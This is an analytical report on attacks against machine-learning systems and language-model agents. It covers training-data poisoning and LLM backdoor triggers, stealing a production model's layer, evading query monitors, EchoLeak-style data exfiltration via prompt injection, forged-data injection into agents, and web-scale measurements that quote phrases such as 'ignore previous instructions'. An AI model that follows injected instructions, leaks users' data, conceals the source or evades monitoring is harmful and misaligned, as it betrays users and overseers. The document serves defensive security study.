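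The attacker can't control some of those numbers, such as how many packets the target's computer sends back. Others depend on each other, so lengthening a connection may also change the average gap between packets. An altered packet must still follow the network's rules, or the receiving computer will discard it, and it must still do the damage the attacker intended. elShehaby and Matrawy say existing studies often don't check whether the altered traffic would still be harmful.

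Three approaches might work in practice, according to elShehaby and Matrawy. The first adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets from an infected computer, which requires no knowledge of the model but can make the traffic easier to detect. The second infers the detector's behaviour from clues such as response times and processor use, but these also change with network load, and collecting them takes long enough for an administrator to notice. In the third, attackers train a substitute model on traffic collected from infected machines. The published version assumed access to half of the target's training data, which the two researchers consider unrealistic.

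They also tested whether retraining protects a detector. They built their own detectors with three types of model, using traffic recorded in 2018, and gave the attacker full knowledge of each. Attacks based on the current model badly reduced the accuracy of all three. They then retrained the models on another day's data and repeated the attacks using the attacker's knowledge from the previous day. Accuracy recovered to more than 90%, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples.

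Retraining could therefore make an attacker's knowledge out of date within a day, unless the attacker gets a new copy of the model. But the experiment used only three days of data from a public collection and didn't test a commercial detector. A company that updates its model every few months would leave an attacker much more time. The review's argument is stronger than the experiment's, because each obstacle it describes applies even to an attacker with a good algorithm. But the review mostly covers outsiders, and an intruder already inside the network may be able to learn by trial and error.

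### Altering training data cheaply

Raff and colleagues put the probability of a poisoning attack close to zero for most companies. They expected that an attacker would need influence over the company's data or its labelling staff, and recommended digitally signing each example and its label so that later changes could be detected. But some companies train on material from the open web, which an attacker can alter without breaking into the company's systems.

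*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes how an attacker can change the images in a dataset after its release. The makers of very large image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images. People training a model download the images later, when some of the domain names have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and put different images at the same addresses. The researchers calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, for $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

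They also found a way to poison datasets that include Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before a copy is made. The copy will still contain the edit even if volunteers remove it from the site within minutes.

Both weaknesses have inexpensive remedies. Dataset makers can publish a digital fingerprint of each image, similar to the signatures that Raff and colleagues recommend, so that anyone downloading the image can reject a changed version. Checking fingerprints also excludes images that a website has changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing, and doesn't protect against images that were already malicious when the dataset makers found them. Wikipedia's copies would be safer if they were made at less predictable times or if editors had longer to undo changes before each copy.

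Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply someone could have inserted the data, but they did not poison anyone's model. Whether 0.01% of a dataset is enough depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a different result for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger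 appeared. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably.

The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet the attacker needed no more documents to poison it. 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attacker had needed a fixed share, say 0.1%, poisoning that model would have taken hundreds of millions of words. One person could write or generate 250 documents in a day. The finding also makes the survey by Grosse and colleagues, in which few participants drew 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, less reassuring for companies, because a very small share could be enough, at least for language models.

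However, the attack in this study only made the model produce gibberish. The researchers said that more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training, might not follow the same pattern. They also placed the documents in the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past the filters that AI companies use to choose text, and the backdoor would have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

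Neither study measured harm to a deployed product or its users. Together they make it hard to dismiss poisoning as too expensive or as needing too much data. The larger uncertainties are whether the attacker's documents will reach the final training set and whether the resulting behaviour will be useful to the attacker.

### Recovering part of a production model

An outsider can attempt extraction with only an ordinary customer's access. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 35.3% of participants gave outsiders the access that most model-stealing attacks require, although many limited the number of queries. Copying a large commercial language model's parameters section by section seemed unlikely until Carlini and colleagues (2024) published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

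They recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, called Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in query fees. To choose its next word, a language model first reduces the text so far to a list of numbers, *h*. Its last layer, a table of parameters *W*, turns that list into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary:

*z* = *Wh*.

The list of scores *z* may have tens of thousands of entries, while *h* has only one or two thousand in models like these. Every list of scores is a combination of the columns of *W*, whatever the input. An attacker who collects enough lists can therefore count the independent columns, which reveals the length of *h*. Standard linear algebra then recovers *W*, except for an unknown transformation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

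OpenAI's service returned information about only the few most likely words, not the full list of scores, but it let customers raise the score of any word. The researchers used this feature to push one word after another into the visible list, then subtracted the boost to find each word's original score.

The method also revealed the length of *h* in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model OpenAI was selling at the time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the model's entire last layer would have cost less than $2,000. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent or hinder the attack. OpenAI restricted the combination of features that had made the attack cheap.

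This attack succeeded against a real product at a known price, and it yielded parameters that the company had meant to keep secret. But the attacker would get only one layer. A working copy would also need the layers that turn text into *h*, which perform most of the model's computation. The researchers could also describe exactly what the attack required, so the companies could remove one of those requirements without retraining their models.

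A thief who wants a model's abilities rather than its exact parameters can train an imitation on its answers. Raff and colleagues doubt that this is usually worthwhile, because the imitation will be no better than the original and the thief will always be behind. They point out that volunteers reproduced much of the ability of an early GPT model and released the result for free about a year later. Their argument is weaker if the original was expensive to develop and the thief would accept a slightly worse copy.

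### Do researchers judge attacks too leniently?

Reviewers usually expect a new defence against evasion to withstand an attacker who knows exactly how it works and can query the model without limit. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that reviewers apply no comparable standard to new attacks, so an attack paper can assume generous access without explaining how anyone would obtain it. They think this has discouraged work on ordinary security measures around a model. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM software library either filter the model's inputs or try to improve the model.

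Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper from a leading security conference, in which a hospital employee looks at a patient's record improperly and hides this by making other requests that seem normal. The paper assumes the employee has full access to the model that checks for suspicious requests. Even an attacker with only partial knowledge of the hospital's access log was assumed to know of about 24,749 requests in a week. They estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Each patient might account for several requests, but the gap would still be very large. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could probably bypass the model altogether.

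Eykholt and colleagues then tested monitoring, a defence that most evaluations leave out. Attackers searching for an adversarial example usually send many almost identical inputs, so a service can detect the repetition and block the sender. The researchers attacked an image classifier they had trained, making 100 attempts with each method. Without monitoring, every attempt eventually succeeded. They then added Blacklight, a detector that compared each new input with the last 50. With Blacklight and a hardened model, the white-box attack succeeded 7 times out of 100 and the black-box attack 13 times.

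An attacker who suspects such monitoring can send harmless images between the suspicious ones. With 35 harmless rounds between attacks, the white-box method succeeded only 25 times out of 100, but success rose to almost 100% when the gap was long enough to clear the detector's memory. Without monitoring, the black-box attack had needed about 15 rounds against the hardened model, so a gap of 50 would add roughly 700 harmless queries, a small obstacle on a service with unlimited queries. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts, unless the service compared inputs from different customers.

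Eykholt and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can get around the detector, but argue that the attacker has to guess the length of the detector's memory and that a wrong guess may alert the defender. Even a defence that only slows an attack gives staff time to respond.

Researchers have good reason to test defences strictly. Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that many published defences failed once the attacker adapted to them. In a passage that Eykholt and colleagues quote, Athalye's group wrote that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". A product may stay in use for years, which gives attackers time to learn its secrets, share their tools and wait for a mistake. Users need to know if a defence works only because nobody has yet found out how it operates.

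However, worst-case tests don't measure how likely the worst case is. Cylance had to expect attackers with full knowledge of its product because they could buy copies. A company that keeps its intrusion detector and alerts private can reasonably assume that attackers are unlikely to have that much knowledge, and spend more on detecting intruders who are trying to gain it.

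## What changed when language models began to read untrusted text and act on it?

An attacker who fools a malware detector or a car's traffic-sign recognition system gets a wrong answer about one input. Companies now connect language models to mailboxes, browsers and programmers' command lines, where misreading a sentence can lead a model to send a message, make a purchase or run a program. The attacker often needs no algorithm to craft the attack and no account on the target system. The newest models resist these attacks much better than the models of 2025, but nobody has found a general fix.

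### How text becomes an action

An agent works in a loop. The developer writes standing instructions, and the user adds a request, such as a summary of today's email. The agent's software puts both into one stretch of text, called the context, and passes it to the model. The model replies with an answer or a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something, such as fetch the mail. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and passes everything back to the model. This continues until the task is finished.

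An indirect prompt injection reaches the model through a tool. When a mail tool fetches an email telling the assistant to forward confidential messages, the attacker's instruction enters the same context as the user's request. Developers train models to give priority to the user, but this is a learned tendency that no software enforces. If the model treats the attacker's instruction as part of its task, it produces a tool call to forward the messages. The software can't check whether the user wanted this, so it sends them.

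Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give a formal version. In simplified notation, let *I* be the instructions, *D* the data that the tools fetched, and *A* the attacker's text hidden in that data. The attack succeeds when

LLM(*I*, *D* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *D*).

In words, the model responds almost as if the attacker had typed the text into the instructions.

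Some injections can do little harm. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the worst result is an undeserved interview. If a model has tools, David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use all of them.

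### What the attacker needs

To compute an adversarial example, an attacker needs a copy of the model, a good substitute or many queries. The same approach exists for language models, but it takes a lot of computation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) cite a well-known algorithm that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a phrase about 20 words or word fragments long. At most 17% of the company staff that Grosse and colleagues surveyed would have allowed outsiders that many queries.

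Nasr and colleagues report that expert humans routinely outperform algorithms at attacking language models. With images, a simple algorithm could break defences far more reliably than any person could. Practitioners had discounted attacks on classifiers partly because criminals didn't do the mathematics, but people attacking a language model usually do better by trial and error.

Attackers also need little access. Anyone can send an email, review a product or comment on a public software project. Anthropic points out that one piece of text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

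Attackers still face some of the spammer's difficulties. They may not know which model will read the text or what tools it has, and they may never learn why an attempt failed. But if the target is a commercial assistant, they can often subscribe and practise on it. The hardest part may be getting something valuable out of the system after the model has misread the text.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) retraces the attack from Aim's account. The attacker, an outsider with no access to Copilot, only sent an email to an employee.

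The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as a normal business request. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. It followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent those details to the attacker's server.

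The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image. The email also contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer revealed where the instructions came from. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open a link or attachment, though the employee did have to ask Copilot something that brought up the email.

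Three safeguards should have stopped the attack:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block emails containing instructions for Copilot | The email seemed to address its human reader |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing links |
| List of approved sites | Stop the browser loading images from unknown sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request |

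Only the classifier's failure in EchoLeak was specific to AI. The link filter was incomplete, as filters in ordinary software often are, and Reddy and Gujral classify the misuse of the Teams service as server-side request forgery, a familiar weakness in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request. Because the attack also depended on these conventional weaknesses, Microsoft could break the attack chain without making the model immune to injection.

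Microsoft had started on a fix by April and patched its servers in May, about four months after Aim's report. Customers did not have to do anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes that type of link and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers a way to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

Microsoft said it knew of no attack on customers that used EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores measure what an attacker could do. Reddy and Gujral call prompt injection "comparable in severity to conventional cyberattacks", which is fair as a description of the scores, but EchoLeak caused no known loss to compare with the losses from other attacks.

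Researchers found a similar attack, called ShadowLeak, on another company's product. Hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent find sensitive information in the user's Gmail account and leak it by visiting a web address that contained it. The request came from the service's own computers, so monitoring on the victim's computer might have shown nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests.

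### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not work here

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a command, and a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the database a command with blanks and supplying the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

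A language model has no equivalent of the blanks. It predicts the next word or word fragment from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can label outside text or train the model to ignore orders in it, but these measures only make mistakes less likely. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

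David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable. He also fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection by building the technology into most of their products and dealing with the breaches afterwards.

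This argument rules out a guarantee that a model will never make this mistake, but it doesn't set a minimum success rate for attacks. A model could in principle make the mistake so rarely that few attackers would bother trying.

### Forged facts instead of orders

Most defences against prompt injection check data for hidden instructions. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described agent data injection, an attack that contains no such instructions. The attacker disguises false information as data from the agent's own tools, such as the sender of an email or the result of an earlier check. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on the false information.

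A mail tool, for example, gives the model a record of each email, with punctuation separating the sender's name from the message. The mail service fills in the name, but the sender can write anything in the message. An attacker can therefore write a message that seems to end partway through, followed by text that looks like a second email from a trusted colleague. A language model may read this as two emails, whereas an ordinary program would process it as one because it follows strict rules about punctuation.

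The false punctuation can mislead a model even when it isn't exactly right. Software often defends against injected quotation marks by "escaping" them, or adding a symbol that marks them as plain text. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, escaped quotation marks still misled the model 41.8% of the time, and dollar signs in place of quotation marks misled it 38.8% of the time. Removing every suspicious character worked much better, but it damaged web links and file names that the model needed.

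Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on products that people were already using:

| What the attacker forged | Where the attacker put it | Products affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button | A product review | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | The agent clicked "Buy Now" when it meant to open more reviews |
| A comment's author | A discussion of a software bug | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent ran the attacker's command as if a project maintainer had recommended it |
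| The record of a code check | A proposed change to a program | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent accepted malicious code without inspecting it |

The false button did not work on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, because Atlas gives each item on a page a random label that an attacker can't easily predict. The three affected browser products numbered the items in order.

Several of these products asked the user for approval first. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but did not tell the user which item it would click or why. The coding agents gave reasons for running a command, but those reasons relied on the forged fact and so looked sound. Choi and colleagues conclude that users would probably approve, but they tested models and agents, not people, so the real approval rate is unknown. A developer could discover the deception by opening the proposed code, but that would defeat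 much of the purpose of having an agent review it.

In tests separate from the product demonstrations, the researchers tried forged data on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests with structured records and 33.3% to 100% of tests with web pages. They then gave an agent using GPT-5.2 a set of simulated office tasks. Conventional injections, which hide orders in the text, succeeded only 0.2% of the time, but forged data still succeeded 49.1% of the time.

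A classifier that screened incoming text detected none of the 108 forged-data attacks. Other defences helped, but the only one that stopped every attack also made the agent far less useful:

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules restricting tool use | 22.2% | 81.4% |
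| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

The attacker must know how the agent formats its data. Anyone can read this in the code of an open-source tool, but for some products the researchers had to get the model to reveal it. Choi told The Hacker News that this worked on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, with varying effort. The three companies confirmed that the attack was valid, but he had not heard of any fix, released or planned. There were no public reports of criminals using the attack.

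The six models date from 2025, and Choi and colleagues did not test the models' successors. But the results show that a low attack success rate for one type of injection may not carry over to another.

### Published defences against determined attackers

Nasr and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two mainly addressed jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. For most of the defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, generally after testing with fixed lists of known attacks or with algorithms that took no account of the defence.

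Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In one method, a language model proposed an injection, received a score for the result and kept improving the injection. Success rates exceeded 90% for most defences. Two defences used extra wording to keep the model on the user's task. They had allowed as few as 1% of fixed attacks, but more than 95% of adapted attacks succeeded. For a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four detectors let through 71% of adapted attacks.

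Many successful injections looked harmless. Some presented the attacker's goal as company policy, or as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. A filter that blocked all such sentences would also block a lot of ordinary office email.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In a selected group of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A single success by any participant counted, so one criminal working alone should expect to do worse.

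These tests also gave attackers the kind of advantages that Eykholt and colleagues criticised in classifier research. The automated attacker had plenty of computing power, and when attacking a detector it could see the detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their results are therefore strong evidence against claims of near-complete protection, but don't show how often a typical criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited defence that blocks unsophisticated attacks.

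### How well the newest models resist

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection. It compares different companies' models using 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The attacks came from the security firm Gray Swan, which built on a public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026).

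| Model | Chance of success in 1 attempt | Chance of at least one success in 15 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Meta's Muse Spark did best among the other companies' models, at 16.5% after 15 attempts. Anthropic published this comparison of its product with its competitors', although Gray Swan developed the test with other AI companies and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns, citing Nasr and colleagues, that such tests can give false confidence.

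It therefore reports tests with attackers who refined their methods as well. These are the results for Opus 5 when it used extended reasoning:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success after adding safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
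| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 resists these attacks much better than Opus 4.8. In the browser test without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, with at least one success in 81 of the 129 scenarios. The safeguards made an even bigger difference, reducing the number of scenarios with a successful attack to one for Opus 4.8 and none for Opus 5. They check text entering the model and use a classifier to block dangerous actions.

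Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't prove the risk is zero. If 2.3% of all possible situations were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Real situations may also differ from the test. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's results, which does not clearly include agent data injection. On the other hand, the attackers in Anthropic's test could practise on the scenarios, and most criminals would not have that advantage.

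Progress is harder to follow from one card to the next. Citing the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts in a coding environment had failed. Attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time in its coding test. The newer model may have been weaker, or the attackers may have been stronger. Results in the February card also varied greatly by setting. An attacker who could reach Opus 4.6 through a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Most companies don't publish enough detail for such comparisons, and VentureBeat described Anthropic's separate figures for each setting as unusual.

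### What a 1% success rate means after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For an attack that works 1% of the time, this gives:

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

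Real attempts are often not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan test. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the reported figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts, while others gave way early.

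The screen-based test of Opus 5 is an extreme example. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the successes would have been spread across about nine of the 14 scenarios. A company whose system resembled the vulnerable scenario would be in much more danger than the average suggests, and companies whose systems resembled the other scenarios would be in less.

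Attempts also affect each other when attackers or defenders learn from them. An attacker who sees why an injection failed can improve the next one, but a defender who notices the failure can block the sender. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably need several tries to get an injection right.

The calculation is different for an attacker who wants many victims. If 10,000 assistants read a malicious page and each has a 1% chance of following its instructions, the attack succeeds 100 times on average, even if the outcomes aren't independent. But if all the assistants use the same model and settings, nearly all might ignore the instructions or nearly all might follow them.

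### Limiting what a misled model can do

Companies can also reduce the harm by restricting the model's permissions. David C repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to any tool the stranger wasn't allowed to use. The email might still mislead the model, but ordinary software would block the resulting tool call.

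EchoLeak shows how this kind of limit can help. If the employee's software had refused to load any outside image, Copilot could still have put confidential details in its answer, but they would not have gone to the attacker automatically. This protection would have worked whether or not the model recognised the email as malicious.

Restricting an agent's permissions also makes it less useful. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions, but an office assistant needs to do both. It may have to read a customer's email, look up the customer's order in a private file and send a reply. Strict controls can prevent much of this work, as they did for the agent that completed only 36.5% of its tasks. More flexible rules have to specify when each action is safe, and the rules that Choi and colleagues tested still let 22.2% of forged-data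 attacks through.

Some companies can avoid the problem by dividing the work between agents. An agent that researches public websites may not need access to the company's mail, and one that handles confidential files may not need to read anything from outsiders. This doesn't help when the attacker only wants to influence the answer. A hidden line in a CV can still win its author an interview, because the attack only needs the system to read the CV and score it.

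## How common are prompt injection attempts, and how often do they work?

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack misleads a model, but not how often people attempt one. The public web is the easiest place to look for attempts, because researchers can search archived copies of billions of pages. In 2026 they reported thousands of pages containing text aimed at AI systems. Site owners had written most of it, often to disrupt or repel software that copies their pages. Models rarely obeyed it. Security companies also found a few websites built to defraud AI agents, and criminals were advertising tools for the same purpose.

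### A search of 1.2 billion pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

The researchers started with phrases from published attacks and swapped in synonyms, which gave them 3,963 phrases to search for, such as "ignore previous instructions" and "forget past commands". The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. Many were in tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and checked whether each text was an instruction to a machine. They accepted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, supplied another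 3,312, for a total of 15,387.

The reviewers rejected 57% of the Common Crawl matches, so an unchecked keyword count would have more than doubled the apparent number of injections. Repetition also inflates the total, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections and one host carried 1,262 copies of a message telling models to send users to another site. Injections appeared on about 8 in every million pages and about 11 in every million hosts.

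The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of these pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection, so most of the pages were not part of a sudden increase.

### Who planted the text, and why

Website operators planted 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content to a site, such as a job advertisement or a product listing, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. People who use someone else's website to reach its readers' AI assistants would mostly be in the two smaller groups.

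Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by aim, and some had more than one:

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
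| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The first group, labeled "offensive", makes up 58% of the total, but nearly all of these injections are requests for useless output. One page contains an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Only 157 injections contained commands, such as to delete files or a database.

Much of this disruption was probably meant as self-defence. Of the 2,042 hosts in the study, 1,864 had disruptive text, and at least 1,617 of those must also have had text meant to protect data. About 1,000 hosts shared one message, however, so these were not all independent decisions. A site owner who tells a scraper to return random numbers is interfering with someone else's software, but isn't trying to steal anything.

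Some of the smaller groups could do more damage. In one example, a job candidate used hidden text to tell the model to give the candidate a perfect score and take five points from everyone else. David C described this attack on a recruiter's system, and people have tried it. The study found 48 injections that promoted job candidates, on 23 hosts.

About 87% of the injections were hidden from readers. Most of these were in places that browsers never display, mainly response headers, which are technical information that a server sends before the page. Others used tiny letters or text close to the background colour. Text counted as hidden by colour if its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, a common accessibility standard, so some readers could probably have read it. Hiding an instruction doesn't prove bad intent, because someone might hide a message meant only for machines to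 avoid cluttering the page for people.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 differently worded injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read the answers to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising the page.

| What the model received | Trials in which it obeyed | Trials that ended in an error |
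|---|---:|---:|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text followed injected instructions most often, at 8% of the time. The other groups of models followed them 2.4% to 3.4% of the time on plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that marks a sentence as hidden, so the injection looks like part of the article.

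The rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some pages were too long for the models to process. Excluding these failed trials raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, still well below the rate for plain text. The longer inputs also contained more ordinary material, which may have made the injection less prominent.

Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, were commercial products of undisclosed size. They followed the injected instructions in 5 of 800 trials and flagged the injection in about a quarter of the 800. In six trials across all the models, the model flagged the injection but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

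These rates are for a single summarising task, and the models had no tools. An agent with tools might be easier or harder to mislead, depending on its instructions and safeguards.

### A million random pages

The two measurements can be combined into a rough estimate:

obeyed injections = pages read × share of pages affected × compliance rate.

Injections appeared on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, so an agent that reads a million random pages will encounter about eight pages with one. It would obey about 0.02 of those injections at the lowest measured compliance rate, 0.2%, and about 0.6 at the highest, 8%. Most of the injections it obeyed would spoil its answer or make it announce that it is a bot.

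Data-stealing injections are far rarer, appearing on ten pages across all three sources. Even if all ten had been in Common Crawl and 8% of the attempts had worked, an agent would have to read about 1.5 billion random pages for each successful attack.

The estimate simplifies in several ways. It assumes one injection per page, though about one page in six had more. The compliance test gave rare and common wordings equal weight, though an agent on the web would mostly encounter the common ones. About 45% of the Common Crawl injections were in headers, which an agent that reads only a page's text would never see.

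How often agents encounter injections also depends on which pages they visit. Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, which should lower the risk for ordinary browsing. But job listings and shopping sites had high rates even among popular domains, and people are likely to send agents to both. Attackers can also manipulate search results so that agents find a malicious page more often.

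If the world's agents together read a billion random pages a day, they would obey between about 16 and 650 injections daily. Any one user would hardly ever be affected, but the total matters to a company whose model runs in many of those agents.

### Google's scan

In April 2026, Google reported its own search of Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly editions each contain two to three billion pages. Google searched for common injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally to the page, and then had people check the results. As in the other study, most initial matches were harmless, and many were teaching material about prompt injection.

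Google sorted what remained into six categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmless prank | Telling the assistant to change its tone |
| Helpful guidance | Asking for certain context in a summary |
| Search promotion | Telling assistants to recommend a business |
| Deterring AI agents | Luring them to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | Asking the model to send out private data |
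| Destruction | Telling it to delete the user's files |

Google considered only the last two malicious: data theft and destructive commands. It found a small number of attempts at data theft, and the example it published was a site owner's experiment. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet put that research to use on a large scale. The destructive commands seemed to come mostly from people experimenting or playing pranks, and Google thought they were unlikely to work.

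The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, it would triple in a year, but two dates are a weak basis for a forecast. Google also published no counts, so the increase could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, which would call for very different responses. Part of the change could also be due to the size of the archive, which varies from month to month.

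Google's more reassuring finding, that advanced attacks were scarce, is stronger evidence than the percentage. Google sells security services and AI products, so it has little to gain by playing down attacks on AI, although it does want people to trust its own agents. It expected attempts to become more frequent and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and AI makes attacks cheaper to prepare.

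### Websites built for fraud

Several security companies have described individual malicious sites. They sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to publicise them. Their reports are good evidence that somebody planted the malicious text, but proving theft requires separate evidence, such as a victim or a matching payment.

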